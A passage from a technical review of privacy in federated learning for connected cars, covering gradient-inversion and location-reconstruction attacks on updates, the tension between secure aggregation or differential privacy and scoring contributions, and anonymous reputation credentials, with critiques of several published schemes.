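**Camera frames.** None of these studies reconstructs a road scene from a car's update. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (Bhujel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a simulated robot navigating indoor rooms. The robot sent a separate gradient for every step, and the attacker trained a network on recordings from similar rooms to reconstruct what the robot saw and did.

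The attack reached 12.9 decibels with the gradient of one frame, 18.7 with eight consecutive frames, and 20.3 with 64. Only part of this gain comes from linking frames, because a simpler method that treated every frame separately reached 16.8. The attacker also identified nearly every action, such as turning left or moving ahead. For a car, the equivalent would be steering and braking.

Keeping only the largest 10% of the gradient's entries barely affected the reconstructed pictures. *Images in Motion?* (2025), a study of leakage from video, also cites work showing that heavily compressed gradients can be vulnerable. Compressing a car's updates to save bandwidth is therefore not a reliable way to protect privacy. But cars would normally train on batches for several steps before uploading, and Bhujel and colleagues acknowledge that this may remove some of the structure their attack uses.

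The evidence is stronger for locations. In *Extracting Spatiotemporal Data from Gradients with Large Language Models*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) attacked models that predict where someone will go next. Their data included New York bus traces and check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing app, with 100 participants from each dataset.

Their attacker searches for a location that fits the gradient, starting from the location it reconstructed in the previous round. A language model, GPT-3.5, suggests five likely places based on the earlier results, and the attacker picks the one nearest to its own estimate. It then combines reconstructions of the same point from several rounds. The table gives the average error, apparently in metres:

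| Data and attack | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 30 | Round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses, general-purpose attack | 43 | 193 | 1,094 | 3,070 |
| Buses, Zheng and colleagues | 17 | 61 | 537 | 959 |
| Check-ins, Zheng and colleagues | 22 | 94 | 664 | 1,247 |

An error of 17 metres is small enough to identify a bus stop and often a house. The error grows as the model improves, because the gradients then contain less information, so a car that joins at the start of a task is the most exposed. Buses follow fixed routes, which makes their positions easier to guess than those of private cars. Each participant also appears to send the result of a single training step, and the attack might do much worse against a car that trained on a week of trips before uploading.

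Gül and colleagues used over 50,000 driver-monitoring pictures, which show drivers texting, drinking or reaching behind them, and gave each simulated client images of three to five people. Their design accounts for gradient inversion by an eavesdropper, among other threats. They measured how accurate the model remained when attackers poisoned or intercepted updates, but not how much of a driver's picture an attacker could rebuild. The nearest evidence on reconstruction comes from Guo and colleagues, who recovered small photographs of celebrities' faces fairly well when clients fine-tuned part of a large model.

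### What a lasting identity adds

Linking a participant's updates across rounds makes some reconstructions more accurate. Zheng and colleagues found that starting the reconstruction from the previous round's location, instead of from random noise, reduced the error on all three datasets. The server can do that only if it knows that both updates came from the same participant. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists leakage that builds up over several rounds as one of the newer forms of attack.

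As with membership inference, a reconstructed scene is more sensitive if the server can link it to a particular car. The upload time gives the latest possible date of the car's visit, and tools that estimate where a photograph was taken could locate scenes that the server doesn't recognise.

Even an attack that rarely works can reveal a car's travel history if the server can link the car's updates across rounds. Suppose one update in 200 yields a recognisable place. A car that joins 1,000 rounds under one reputation identity would reveal about five places to the server, and four places with times were enough to single out most people in the phone-location study described earlier. If the car changed pseudonyms every round, the server couldn't connect the five places unless it matched the updates by their content, as Akarma and colleagues did in simulation.

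A server can also keep old updates and attack them again when better reconstruction methods appear. If it has stored a reputation identity with each update, any image it later recovers will already be linked to a vehicle.

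## How privacy protection of updates interferes with scoring

Membership inference, linking and reconstruction attacks all work best on individual updates, which a publisher also needs to score vehicles. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes research on privacy and research on filtering poisoned updates as having conflicting goals, because privacy methods are meant to make updates indistinguishable, while filters rely on differences between them.

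### A sum that can't be taken apart

In the earlier example of secure aggregation, A, B and C had updates of 0.06, −0.03 and 0.04. The random masks that each pair shared turned these into messages of 7.06, 1.97 and −8.96, which add up to the correct change of 0.07 and give a new parameter of 0.57. To calculate C's leave-one-out score, the publisher needs a model without C. But the messages from A and B add up to 9.03, because the masks they share with C no longer cancel. The parameter would be 9.53 instead of about 0.53, and testing that model would reveal nothing about C. Shapley values and similarity scores fail for the same reason. If C were a free rider that returned the model unchanged, its message would be −9.00, which looks as random as −8.96.

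One way around this is to score vehicles on something other than their updates. In *Secure FLOATING* (Khan and Ozbay, 2025), road users announce where they are about to go, and neighbours endorse those whose announcements match their own predictions. Updates stay hidden, but the shared model includes only those from vehicles that a majority of neighbours endorsed. This catches a car that lies about its route, but not one that announces its route honestly and trains on mislabelled images.

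### Letting vehicles do the scoring

Each vehicle knows its own update, so it can subtract that update from the new model or add it to the old one. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, use this to build two scores that work under secure aggregation. The table applies them to the earlier example in which A, B and C would add 40, 40 and 10 points of accuracy alone, any two would add 50, and all three would add 60:

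| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Leave-one-out | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fair-Private | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Everybody-Else | 21.25 | 21.25 | 17.5 |

Fair-Private averages what a vehicle adds when it joins last and what it adds on its own, then scales the averages so they sum to the total gain. The result equals the Shapley value in this case but usually only approximates it. Each vehicle calculates and reports its own result, so a dishonest owner can report a higher one.

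Everybody-Else scores each vehicle using only the other vehicles' reports. B reports that A and C add 20 points to B's model and 50 on their own. C reports that A and B add 50 in both cases. The four figures average 42.5, and A gets half of that because each report covers two vehicles. No owner can raise their own score, but an owner can lower everyone else's by reporting low figures. The method also gives weak vehicles too much credit. In an example from Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, a participant that adds nothing gets a quarter of the total.

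In tests with nine participants and four image datasets, the Everybody-Else ranking had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.97 with the exact Shapley ranking, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for leave-one-out. The correlation weakened somewhat when the number of participants rose from six to 15. On CIFAR-10, the correlation with an approximate Shapley ranking fell from 0.96 to 0.86.

The method was designed for a few organisations that take part in every round, and it suits them better than a fleet. Any two vehicles' scores are based on the same reports, except the ones they made themselves, so the scores converge as the fleet grows. With 100 vehicles, the best and worst scores would differ by only about 1%. Every vehicle also needs a copy of the test set, and an owner could train on it.

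### Scoring by group

The publisher can instead divide the fleet into groups, run secure aggregation within each, and score the group totals. Suppose honest vehicles contribute 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a free rider contributes nothing:

| Group size | Chance of guessing who sent a recovered image | Drop in the average from one free rider | Normal variation between groups | Drop divided by variation |
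|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certain | 1.00 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1 in 5 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 1 in 25 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.7 |

Larger groups hide each vehicle's update better but make its contribution harder to score. In a group of 25, a free rider's effect is smaller than the ordinary difference between two honest groups. Even when the publisher correctly identifies a bad group of five, it can't tell which vehicle is responsible, so four honest owners lose pay along with the free rider.

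Overlapping groups help identify which car sent a bad update. *FedGT* (2023) takes this idea from group testing, which finds infected people by testing pooled samples. Suppose nine cars form a three-by-three grid, and each row and each column is a group. If the second row and the third column look bad, the bad update probably came from the car where they cross. If two cars in different rows and columns send bad updates, four cars fall under suspicion, two of them wrongly. *MUD-PQFed* (2022) uses the same crossing rule to catch participants that submit malformed messages. It also makes each participant commit to its update, so that it can't send a good version to one group and a bad version to another.

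Overlap also weakens the protection. If the server had the sum for every pair in the first example (0.03 for A and B, 0.10 for A and C, 0.01 for B and C), it could recover A's update, 0.06, by adding the first two sums, subtracting the third and halving the result.

Groups can also overlap over time. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues mention Quality Inference, a scoring method that relies on a different random set of participants joining each round. The property-inference attack on secure aggregation described earlier also relies on this, so a server that can work out which car keeps sending poor updates can probably also work out which car holds a particular record.

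### What noise does to a similarity score

With local differential privacy, the server does receive individual updates, but noisy ones. Suppose a car clips its update to length 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of 10,000 parameters. The noise on each parameter is small, but its total length is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.1^2} = 10$$

The real update has length 1 and the message containing it has length about 10.05, so its cosine similarity to any reference falls to about a tenth. Scores of 0.80 and 0.75 become 0.080 and 0.075, each with a random error of about 0.01, so the server can no longer rank those two cars. It can still separate 0.80 from 0.20 if it has a clean reference, such as an update it trained itself. However, a cut-off of 0.5 chosen for clean updates would reject every car.

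Comparing two vehicles' updates with each other is less reliable, because both are noisy. A similarity of 0.80 shrinks to 0.008, which is less than the random error. Krum, FoolsGold and similar methods depend on such comparisons.

This amount of noise also protects privacy only weakly. The formula from the section on membership inference gives an epsilon of about 98 for a single round. Noise of 1 per parameter would lower that to about 5, but the random error would then be too large for even the comparison with a clean reference to work.

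Averaging the cars' messages reduces the noise that reaches the model. When each message carries noise of length 10, the noise in the average has a length of 1 with 100 cars and 0.1 with 10,000. In tests on search ranking, *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) reports that noise at an epsilon of 4.5 led to poor performance with ten participants but had little or no effect with 100 or 1,000. A larger fleet doesn't help with scoring, since the noise in each car's own message stays the same.

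The publisher could average one car's score over 100 rounds, which would cut the random error from 0.01 to 0.001. This requires recognising the car in every round, and epsilon grows with each round. The same averaging would also make a membership test more accurate. *Evaluation of Differential Privacy Mechanisms on Federated Learning* (2025) describes having the server add the noise, which would let scoring work normally but give no protection from the server.

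### Filtering encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add encrypted numbers, and in some versions multiply them, without decrypting them, so a server could in principle compare updates it can't read. *A blockchain based privacy-preserving federated learning scheme for Internet of Vehicles* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses homomorphic encryption with a modified Multi-Krum. Its system, BPFL, filters and combines vehicles' encrypted models on a blockchain and pays rewards based on reputation.

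Whoever runs such a filter learns at least which updates it rejected, which is also the information needed for a reputation score. The vehicles have to trust the holders of the decryption key not to decrypt individual updates. In another team's later simulation, with 32 vehicles and eight roadside units, BPFL reached 95.56% accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a round took about 31 seconds, compared with 21 for ordinary federated learning.

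Other designs do more of the scoring under encryption. *Lancelot* (2024) runs Krum on fully encrypted updates, and *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (2022) calculates Shapley values securely, with the help of a second server if necessary. The details are easy to get wrong. PEFL, an earlier scheme for finding poisoned updates under encryption, revealed every user's full gradient to one of its servers, according to *Comments on "Privacy-Enhanced Federated Learning Against Poisoning Adversaries"* (2024).

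*Privacy-Preserving Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning Scheme in Vehicular Networks* (2025) replaces encryption with masks that take less computation, but the published equations seem to have a similar flaw. Each vehicle multiplies its update by a number that all the vehicles share, then adds a private mask issued by a trusted third party. With a multiplier of 100, an update of 2 and a mask of 7, the vehicle sends 207. The vehicles unmask the fleet's average by dividing by 100 and dropping the remainder. The same step turns 207 back into 2, so a server operator who owned one car in the fleet would know the multiplier and could read every vehicle's update.

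The filter in that scheme relies on each vehicle to calculate and report its own distance from the average, so an attacker can report an ordinary one. The server then keeps the vehicles whose distance is within one median absolute deviation of the median. By definition, that range contains about half the vehicles, so the server would reject the other half in every round, even with no attackers. The paper incorrectly says the range covers about 85% of normally distributed values.

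### Proving something about a hidden update

*Federated Learning with Assured Privacy and Reputation-Driven Incentives for Internet of Vehicles* (2026) describes FLARE, a system in which each vehicle encrypts its update and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The server adds up the encrypted updates, and a group of notaries jointly decrypts the total.

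The statement is that the update's squared length, $S$, is at least a threshold $\theta$. The vehicle also discloses $S$ itself, and its share of the reward is proportional to

$$\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{\theta}\right) \times \text{a score for the computing resources it supplied}$$

The length of an update measures how far it would move the model, regardless of direction. The updates (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have a squared length of 25 and earn the same, although the second would undo the first. Multiplying an update by ten multiplies $S$ by 100. For a vehicle that started at the threshold, this raises the logarithm from 0.69 to 4.6, so the vehicle earns nearly seven times as much for no extra work.

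FLARE relies on averaging to dilute harmful updates and on reputation to exclude the vehicles that send them. But reputation depends on how a vehicle's rewards rank and on recorded violations, and neither changes when an update points in a harmful direction unless something else detects it. The proof covers a vector and the threshold, but in the design as described, nothing ties that vector to the encrypted message, so a vehicle could also prove the length of (3, 4) and encrypt (0, 0).

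Owners have to trust that not enough notaries will collude to decrypt individual updates, and that at least one participant in the initial setup destroyed its secret. Each vehicle's $S$ is also visible to the server and on the blockchain in every round. In a test on one participant's lengths over 100 rounds, a simple membership attack was 52% accurate, barely better than guessing. The test covers only this one attack, and a permanent public series of numbers for each registered vehicle could still help someone link its rounds.

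The FLARE experiments used images of digits, small photographs and lung scans, with 100 simulated participants and a simulated blockchain. FLARE reached 80% accuracy on digits in 32 rounds, compared with 45 rounds for ordinary averaging. Median reputation was 0.84 for honest participants, 0.43 for lazy ones and 0.23 for attackers. Because the reward formula ignores the direction of updates, the attackers' low reputation probably came from recorded violations or low resource scores.

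A round took 67.8 seconds with ten participants and 269.9 with 50. The upload size given in the paper for a model with 11 million parameters is 5.5 megabytes, but the paper's own formula gives 512 bytes per parameter, or about 5.6 gigabytes. At the 4 megabits per second assumed earlier for a moving car, uploading 5.6 gigabytes would take over three hours per round. Packing many parameters into each encrypted number would shrink the upload, but FLARE's protocol encrypts them one at a time.

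### Noise with selective encryption

In SecureDrive-FL, the driver-monitoring design by Gül and colleagues, each car adds noise during training. It then encrypts the larger entries of its update and sends the smaller ones unencrypted, with a list of which entries are encrypted. The server adds up each part across the cars, and the cars decrypt the encrypted total. Since every car must be able to decrypt the same total, a server operator who obtained one car's key could probably read every car's encrypted entries.

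The car encrypts only the entries that reach a cut-off equal to the standard deviation of the noise, about 1.45 per entry. Clipping limits the real signal from a batch of 32 images to about 0.03 for a typical entry of this model, so the choice of which entries to encrypt is mostly random. The published algorithm also multiplies the update by the learning rate before applying the cut-off. With a learning rate of 0.1, hardly any entries would reach it, and the car would send nearly everything unencrypted, protected only by the noise.

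SecureDrive-FL doesn't score cars individually. The server checks the shared model's error on clean test images and discards the whole round if the error is unusually far from its running average. If one car poisons a round and triggers the check, the server also discards the other cars' updates, and the publisher doesn't know which car to exclude.

Gül and colleagues tested the system with six simulated participants, two of which sent poisoned updates in the attack:

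| Method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under poisoning | Running time without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 93.8% | 10.4% | 379 s |
| Krum | 84.4% | 90.2% | 355 s |
| Trimmed mean | 94.4% | 91.4% | 356 s |
| Noise only | 80.0% | 74.0% | 8,848 s |
| SecureDrive-FL | 82.2% | 73.6% | 9,588 s |

Clipping and noise limited the damage without identifying who caused it. Krum and trimmed mean kept about 17 percentage points more accuracy under attack, but they only work if the server can read the updates. Noisy training accounted for most of the 25-fold slowdown, and encryption added about 8% to the running time. Without noise, encrypting only selected entries took 1,254 seconds, compared with 1,238 for encrypting everything. The total epsilon over 120 rounds was about 49, which is a weak privacy guarantee for pictures of drivers.

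### Paying for privacy loss

A publisher can also leave the updates readable, let owners decide how much noise to add, and pay more for less noise. FEDBUD, described earlier, does this. *MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) lists several other schemes that combine payment with differential privacy, including Pain-FL, PrivAim, NICE and CSRA.

MURIM pays for contribution, speed and reliability. It sets no price per unit of epsilon, but its contribution score has much the same effect. The score is the update's length multiplied by the square of its similarity to the overall update, with a minus sign if the two point in opposite directions. In the earlier example, an update of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.64. After noise, its length is about 10 and its similarity 0.08, so it scores 0.064. An owner who adds that much noise loses nine tenths of this part of the pay.

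The server also sets a permitted range for epsilon and treats a participant that adds more noise than allowed as unreliable. It infers excess noise from unusual contribution scores, so it could mistake a car with rare data for one that exceeds the limit. Owners have to trust the server with every noisy update and the identity of its sender, but the system needs neither a blockchain nor secure hardware.

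Madabushi and colleagues simulated 100 participants, ten of whom lied. When everyone had similar data, MURIM removed all ten liars and no honest participants. When data was unevenly divided, the strictest setting also removed all ten liars, but it removed about four honest participants on MNIST and ten on an income dataset.

The privacy results are weak. Membership inference succeeded 46.77% of the time, compared with 47.13% under ordinary averaging without noise and 47.15% under secure aggregation. Secure aggregation hides individual updates completely yet did not lower the success rate, so the test probably measured attacks on the shared model and gives little evidence of what the server could learn from one car.

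Paying people for their privacy also leads those who need money to sell more of their privacy. Suppose two owners would mind the same loss of privacy equally, but a euro matters three times as much to the poorer one. If the richer owner wants €9 a month, the poorer one will accept €3. A publisher that offers €5 recruits only the poorer owner, and a reverse auction would pick that owner first. In the simulations by Riya and colleagues described earlier, participants with the loosest settings were also the easiest to profile. A seller could also expose other people, as a taxi company would by selling its drivers' and passengers' privacy.

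A driver's choice of epsilon can reveal private information. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) gives the example of someone with a sensitive medical condition who chooses a strict setting. Suppose 5% of drivers regularly visit a clinic, and 60% of them choose the strictest setting, compared with 10% of other drivers. Then 24% of the drivers who choose that setting regularly visit the clinic, almost five times the rate among all drivers.

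A truthful auction worsens the privacy problem because it is designed to get each owner to bid their true cost, which here includes how much they have to hide. Noise in the update does not protect the bid. If bids are attached to a lasting reputation identity, the publisher can also see when an owner's price jumps from €2 to €8 and may suspect that something happened that month.

A publisher could avoid the problem by setting one noise level and one rate of pay for everyone. Owners would then reveal only whether they take part, though poorer owners would still be more likely to accept. A high noise level would make individual scores useless, but with a low one, the owners with the most to hide would decline to take part and their cars' data would be lost.

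## Proving a reputation without revealing the vehicle

A designer can leave updates readable and hide which vehicle sent each one. The publisher can then score updates as usual, but each score still has to be added to the right vehicle's record. Designs that attempt this differ mainly in whom the vehicle's owner has to trust.

### Pseudonyms that an authority can trace

The simplest method gives a car a new pseudonym for each update and lets one authority trace every pseudonym back to the car. *FedComm* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this for vehicles, and also identifies and removes malicious ones. Its reported overhead for making and checking the proof that accompanies an update is about 67% lower than in earlier authentication protocols for federated learning.

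*A Conditional Privacy-Preserving Identity-Authentication Scheme for Federated Learning* (2024) sets out a similar system, CPPA-SM2, in full. The authority, typically a traffic-management department, holds a secret number $s$ and publishes $P = sG$, where $G$ is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Calculating $sG$ from $s$ is easy, but ordinary computers can't work backwards. For each update, the car does the following:

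1. It picks a random number $c$ and calculates $cG$ and $cP$.
2. It hashes $cP$ and uses the result to scramble its real identity.
3. It sends $cG$ and the scrambled identity as its pseudonym.

The authority multiplies $cG$ by $s$, which gives the same point as $cP$, and uses that point to unscramble the identity. For example, with ordinary numbers instead of curve points, if $G$ is 1, $s$ is 7 and $c$ is 3, the car sends $cG = 3$ and scrambles its identity with $cP = 21$. The authority multiplies 3 by 7 and also gets 21.

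When a roadside unit detects a harmful update, it sends the car's pseudonym to the authority, which traces the car and changes the key that all members share. Each car holds a secret prime number. The authority broadcasts a single number, and each member divides it by its own prime to get the key as the remainder. If three cars hold 5, 7 and 11, a broadcast of 2,313 gives each of them the key 3. A later broadcast of 2,244 gives the first two cars the new key 4, but the third gets 0 and so doesn't have the new key.

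This stops Sybil attacks and whitewashing as long as the authority registers each car only once. It adds just 292 bytes to an update. However, the published protocol has two serious flaws:

- The car sends its registered public key with every update, and that key never changes. A roadside unit can therefore link all of a car's updates, although the paper lists unlinkability among the system's properties.
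- The authority gives each car a private number equal to $s$ times a hash that the car can calculate itself. If the hash is 5, the car receives 35 and can work out that $s$ is 7. Any registered car could then unmask all the others.

A designer could fix both problems, but owners would still have no protection from a corrupt authority. CPPA-SM2 also bans cars but doesn't score them. To keep a score for each car, the authority would have to trace every update, not only the suspicious ones.

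### Passing updates through other participants

Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2021), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility*, hide the sender without a tracing authority. They designed the protocol for federated learning in general. Suppose car A has an update to send:

1. A encrypts the update so that only the server can read it, signs the package and hands it to car B.
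2. B either delivers the package to the server or, with probability $p$, passes it to another car, which makes the same random choice.
3. The server decrypts the update and decides whether it is good or bad.
4. If it is bad, the car that delivered it shows a signed package from the car before it, and so on back along the path. A has no such package to show, so A loses $\delta$ points of reputation.
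5. If it is good, A and B each prove their role and gain $\delta/2$.

At least three other participants usually keep each car's reputation score. The system picks them by hashing the car's pseudonym, so owners can't choose who keeps their scores. The server starts the search for the car that sent a bad update but doesn't learn which car it was.

Only B shares the reward. If every car on the path got a share, each would deliver the package at once to avoid splitting the reward further, and B would know that A wrote the update. As it is, B can't tell at first whether A wrote the update or only passed it on.

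Reputation gives a car influence. In the experiments, the server discarded half of the updates delivered by cars with a score of 0, a quarter at 0.25 and none at 0.5 or above, before reading them. It also gives a car privacy, because cars with high scores can choose among many partners. A car with a low score may have to use the same partner repeatedly, which makes its updates easier to link.

The simulation had 100 participants, ten of whom sent bad updates 80% of the time. After 500 rounds, the correlation between scores and behaviour was 0.998. The server discarded 2,831 of the 50,000 updates unread, and once the scores had settled, about 80% of the discarded updates were bad. These experiments didn't measure how well the forwarding hid the participants.

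Everyone starts at 0, and negative scores return to 0 after each round, so a cheat gains nothing by re-registering. As described earlier, this disadvantages honest newcomers. A low starting score protects less well against Sybil attacks. In one version, participants create their own identities, so one owner could invent hundreds of cars that deliver each other's updates, and the server would still read half of those updates.

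The protocol also fails if the server and B cooperate, because B knows A's pseudonym and the server can read the update. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues consider this unlikely, since participants would stop helping a server they had caught cheating. In *AnoFel*, Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi (2023) criticise this assumption and the use of fixed pseudonyms, which someone watching network traffic may be able to link to real identities. The assumption is especially weak when a carmaker trains a model on its own fleet, because the carmaker controls the software in every car that could act as B.

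Forwarding needs little computation. For a model with 900,000 parameters, encryption takes about 0.29 seconds, compared with 3,111 seconds for one form of homomorphic encryption. But at a forwarding probability of one half, cars transmit each update three times on average. The detectors described earlier take 8 to 21 minutes to upload, so each car would spend 23 to 62 minutes per round sending its own and other cars' updates.

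### A certificate that a roadside unit updates unseen

An anonymous credential is a certificate whose holder can prove facts about it without showing which certificate it is. Sadiah and Nakanishi (2026), in *A Distributed Anonymous Reputation System for V2X Communication*, use one to carry a car's reputation. They designed the system for messages about traffic and road conditions, but a car could sign model updates in the same way. It works as follows:

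1. **Registration.** The car chooses a secret number and a random serial number and seals both in a commitment, the digital equivalent of a closed envelope. The certification authority signs the commitment with a reputation of 0. This is the car's first certificate.
2. **Showing the level.** At the start of each interval, which might last several hours or a day, the car tells the nearest roadside unit its reputation level (a range of scores) and the serial number of its certificate. It also sends a new commitment containing the same secret, the same reputation and a new serial number. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the certificate is genuine, that the score is within the stated level and that the new commitment matches the certificate.
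3. **Checking for reuse.** The unit looks up the old serial number in a list shared by all roadside units. It refuses a number that is already there, and otherwise adds it.
4. **Registering a key.** The car creates a short-lived key, and the unit signs a certificate for that key which includes the level.
5. **Scoring.** The car signs its messages with the short-lived key. Roadside units rate each message and add up the ratings.
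6. **Updating.** At the end of the interval, the nearest unit adds the total to the reputation inside the commitment, without opening it, and signs the result. This is the car's next certificate.

The last step works because of the form of the commitment:

$$C = g_1^{\zeta}\, g_2^{x}\, g_3^{S}\, g_4^{r}$$

Here $x$ is the car's secret, $S$ the serial number, $r$ the reputation and $\zeta$ a random number that hides the rest. If the car earned 3 points, the unit multiplies $C$ by $g_4^3$. A reputation of 42 becomes 45, because $g_4^{42} \times g_4^{3} = g_4^{45}$. The unit never learns either reputation.

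A car can't skip a bad score, because its old serial number is already on the list and it has no valid certificate to show until it collects the updated one. Nobody can link two intervals through the serial numbers, because the new number stays inside the envelope until the car next uses it. The proof also hides which unit signed the certificate, since knowing the unit would reveal where the car ended its previous interval.

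The registration step, as published, doesn't check which car is asking, so an owner could register the same car repeatedly. The authority would have to check the car's long-term credential and allow each car one registration. The owner would lose no privacy, because the authority never sees the serial numbers. Each car would then get one short-lived key per interval, so its owner couldn't enter it 100 times in the same task.

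Roadside units are a weaker point because a corrupt unit can sign any reputation score, and nobody can audit a hidden score. The authority can revoke the unit, but honest cars whose latest certificate came from it can then no longer prove their reputation, and none of the protocols restores it. A car that received a false score also keeps it if an honest unit has since updated the car's certificate.

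Sadiah and Nakanishi compare their system with BARS, a 2018 design by Lu and colleagues that also puts reputation in certificates without a vehicle's name:

| | BARS | Sadiah and Nakanishi |
|---|---|---|
| Who updates the certificate | Two central authorities together | The nearest roadside unit |
| Who can trace a car | A law enforcement authority | Nobody |
| Who could rebuild a car's movements | The two authorities, if they collude | Neither authority |
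| Main cryptography | Ordinary signatures | One zero-knowledge proof per interval, then ordinary signatures |
| What happens to a malicious car | The authorities can identify and revoke it | It loses reputation |

The proof is about 1.5 kilobytes. The car needs about 30 milliseconds to compute it, and can do most of that work in advance. The roadside unit needs 43 milliseconds to check it, so one processor could check about 23 cars a second. These times are estimates based on timings from a desktop processor, because the system hasn't been built.

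Unless someone has the power to trace vehicles, nobody can identify a car for a court or an insurer after a crash. Reputation is then the only deterrent, and it has little effect on an owner who is about to get rid of the car.

### Hiding who takes part

Taking part in a task can itself be sensitive, for example when the task requires data from a particular area. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi built AnoFel, a system not specific to vehicles, to hide participation. A trusted source first certifies each dataset. This could be a hospital for patient records or the manufacturer for a car's data. The participant then posts a commitment to its data on a public board, with a zero-knowledge proof that an approved source certified the data.

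In each round, the participant adds noise to its update, encrypts the result and posts it with a proof that the participant owns one of the commitments on the board. The proof doesn't reveal which one, so the participant could be anyone who has registered. The participant can also hide which task it is working on by sending encrypted zeros to other tasks at the same time. A committee adds up the encrypted updates, and its members have to cooperate to decrypt the total.

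With 512 participants, registration took under 3 seconds and a training round on handwritten digits took 3.2 seconds. The proof accounted for 1.25 seconds of a round and took under 5 milliseconds to check. Sending the encrypted updates takes much longer, because encryption increased the size of an update for a model with 832,000 parameters from 1.6 to 124 megabytes. That takes about four minutes to send at 4 megabits per second. At about 149 bytes per parameter, an update for the smallest of the road-image detectors described earlier, with 57 million parameters, would take almost five hours to upload at that speed.

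The certified data keep out invented participants, but the published proofs don't stop a participant from posting several updates in one round. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi didn't need to prevent this because they assume that participants follow the protocol during training, but a system that paid for each update would need to. Each car could attach a code calculated from its master key and the round number. Two updates from the same car in one round would then carry the same code, but its codes in different rounds would look unrelated.

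AnoFel's committee decrypts only the total of the cars' updates. This protects owners better than the other designs do, but it also prevents a publisher from scoring cars individually or building up their reputations.

In the zero-knowledge reputation framework of *Security and Verifiability in Federated Learning* (Ghanta, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), each participant proves that its model reached the accuracy it reports, but the proof does not hide the participant's identity. The server uses that accuracy to update a public reputation, which then sets the weight of the same model in the average. Certificates stop Sybil attacks, but the blockchain stores each participant's ID, signature and contribution time, so anyone who can read the ledger can see who took part and when.

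The proof shows that a participant ran the model on its own validation data, not that it trained the model. A free rider could therefore return the shared model unchanged, test it on a few easy images and produce a valid proof of the result. Ghanta and colleagues tested the system with ten participants and 7,023 brain scans. Making one proof took 361 seconds, even for a very small model, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The design suits hospitals that are willing to be named much better than it suits drivers.

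| Design | Sybil attack | Whitewashing | Linking by identifiers | Corrupt authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPA-SM2 | Stops it if each car registers once | Stops it if each car registers once | Fails, because the public key stays the same | Fails |
| Co-utility protocol | Fails if identities are free | Makes it pointless | Works unless the server colludes with other cars | Needs no tracing authority |
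| Sadiah and Nakanishi | Stops it if each car registers once | Stops it if each car registers once | Stops it between intervals | Prevents tracing, but a corrupt unit can forge scores |
| AnoFel | Stops false datasets but not repeated updates | Has no reputation to escape | Stops it | Prevents tracing |
| Ghanta and colleagues | Stops it | Stops it | Fails | Fails |

### The score as an identifier

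Even a perfect proof reveals the statement it proves. Suppose 1,000 cars have scores spread evenly over 100 values. A car that proves its exact score could be any of ten cars, but one that proves only which of five equal levels it is in could be any of 200.

Exact scores also make it easier to link a car's appearances across intervals. If a car shows 42 and then earns 3 points, the roadside unit can narrow it down to the cars showing 45 next time. If ten cars share each score, and perhaps only one of them is nearby, this is often enough to identify the car. Sadiah and Nakanishi use levels instead of exact scores for this reason.

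However, real scores aren't evenly spread. If 900 of the 1,000 cars are in the top level and five are in the bottom one, those five have little privacy. Location narrows the group further. If 50 cars pass a roadside unit in a morning, an even spread over five levels leaves ten in each. A car that moves up a level also stands out if few others do so on the same day.

A car reveals less by proving only that its score is above the publisher's threshold than by revealing its reputation level. If there are five levels of 200 cars each and the threshold is the bottom of the third, the car could be any of 600 cars instead of any of 200. Publishers would have to agree on a few thresholds, because a publisher that could set a new one each time could narrow down a car's exact score.

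### Timing, routes and payments

An anonymous credential hides the link between two certificates, but a roadside unit can still infer it when one key expires and a car at the same spot registers another a second later. Trackers link pseudonyms in much the same way. Sadiah and Nakanishi suggest giving cars different interval boundaries so that they don't all contact a unit at once, but this makes linking easier, because a car that renews at 7:43 every morning is recognisable. It would be safer for many cars to renew together.

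Everything a car sends within an interval is linkable by design. A day-long interval can cover a commute in both directions, including home and workplace. Five-minute intervals would reveal much less and require only modest computing. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, they would make 1.2 million proofs a day, which one processor could check in about 14 hours.

The list of used serial numbers would grow by about 47 megabytes a day, and the roadside units would have to keep their copies in sync. If two units were out of contact, a car could show the same certificate to both and get two keys. A training task would also run over several intervals, so the publisher would have to score each round separately.

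A server may also recognise a car by its updates, as described earlier, and the updates can even reveal where a trip began. In *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks*, Salehi, Aras and colleagues (2026) simulated cars that learned routes together. After 100 rounds, an attacker could infer a car's starting road from unprotected updates 91% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Randomising the updates cut this to 22% or 30%, depending on the method. The epsilon was 0.3, but it applied to each parameter separately, so the privacy guarantee for a whole update is much weaker.

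Payment can still reveal the owner. If a publisher pays €2.37 for a task and an owner receives a bank transfer of €2.37 the next day, the matching amounts link the owner's name to the task. Paying fixed amounts once a month would hide individual tasks better. The car could also keep a hidden balance in its certificate alongside its reputation, and the roadside unit could add money to it the same way it adds points. The owner would occasionally withdraw a round sum and would have to prove that the balance covers it. The withdrawal would still show that the owner takes part in some tasks.

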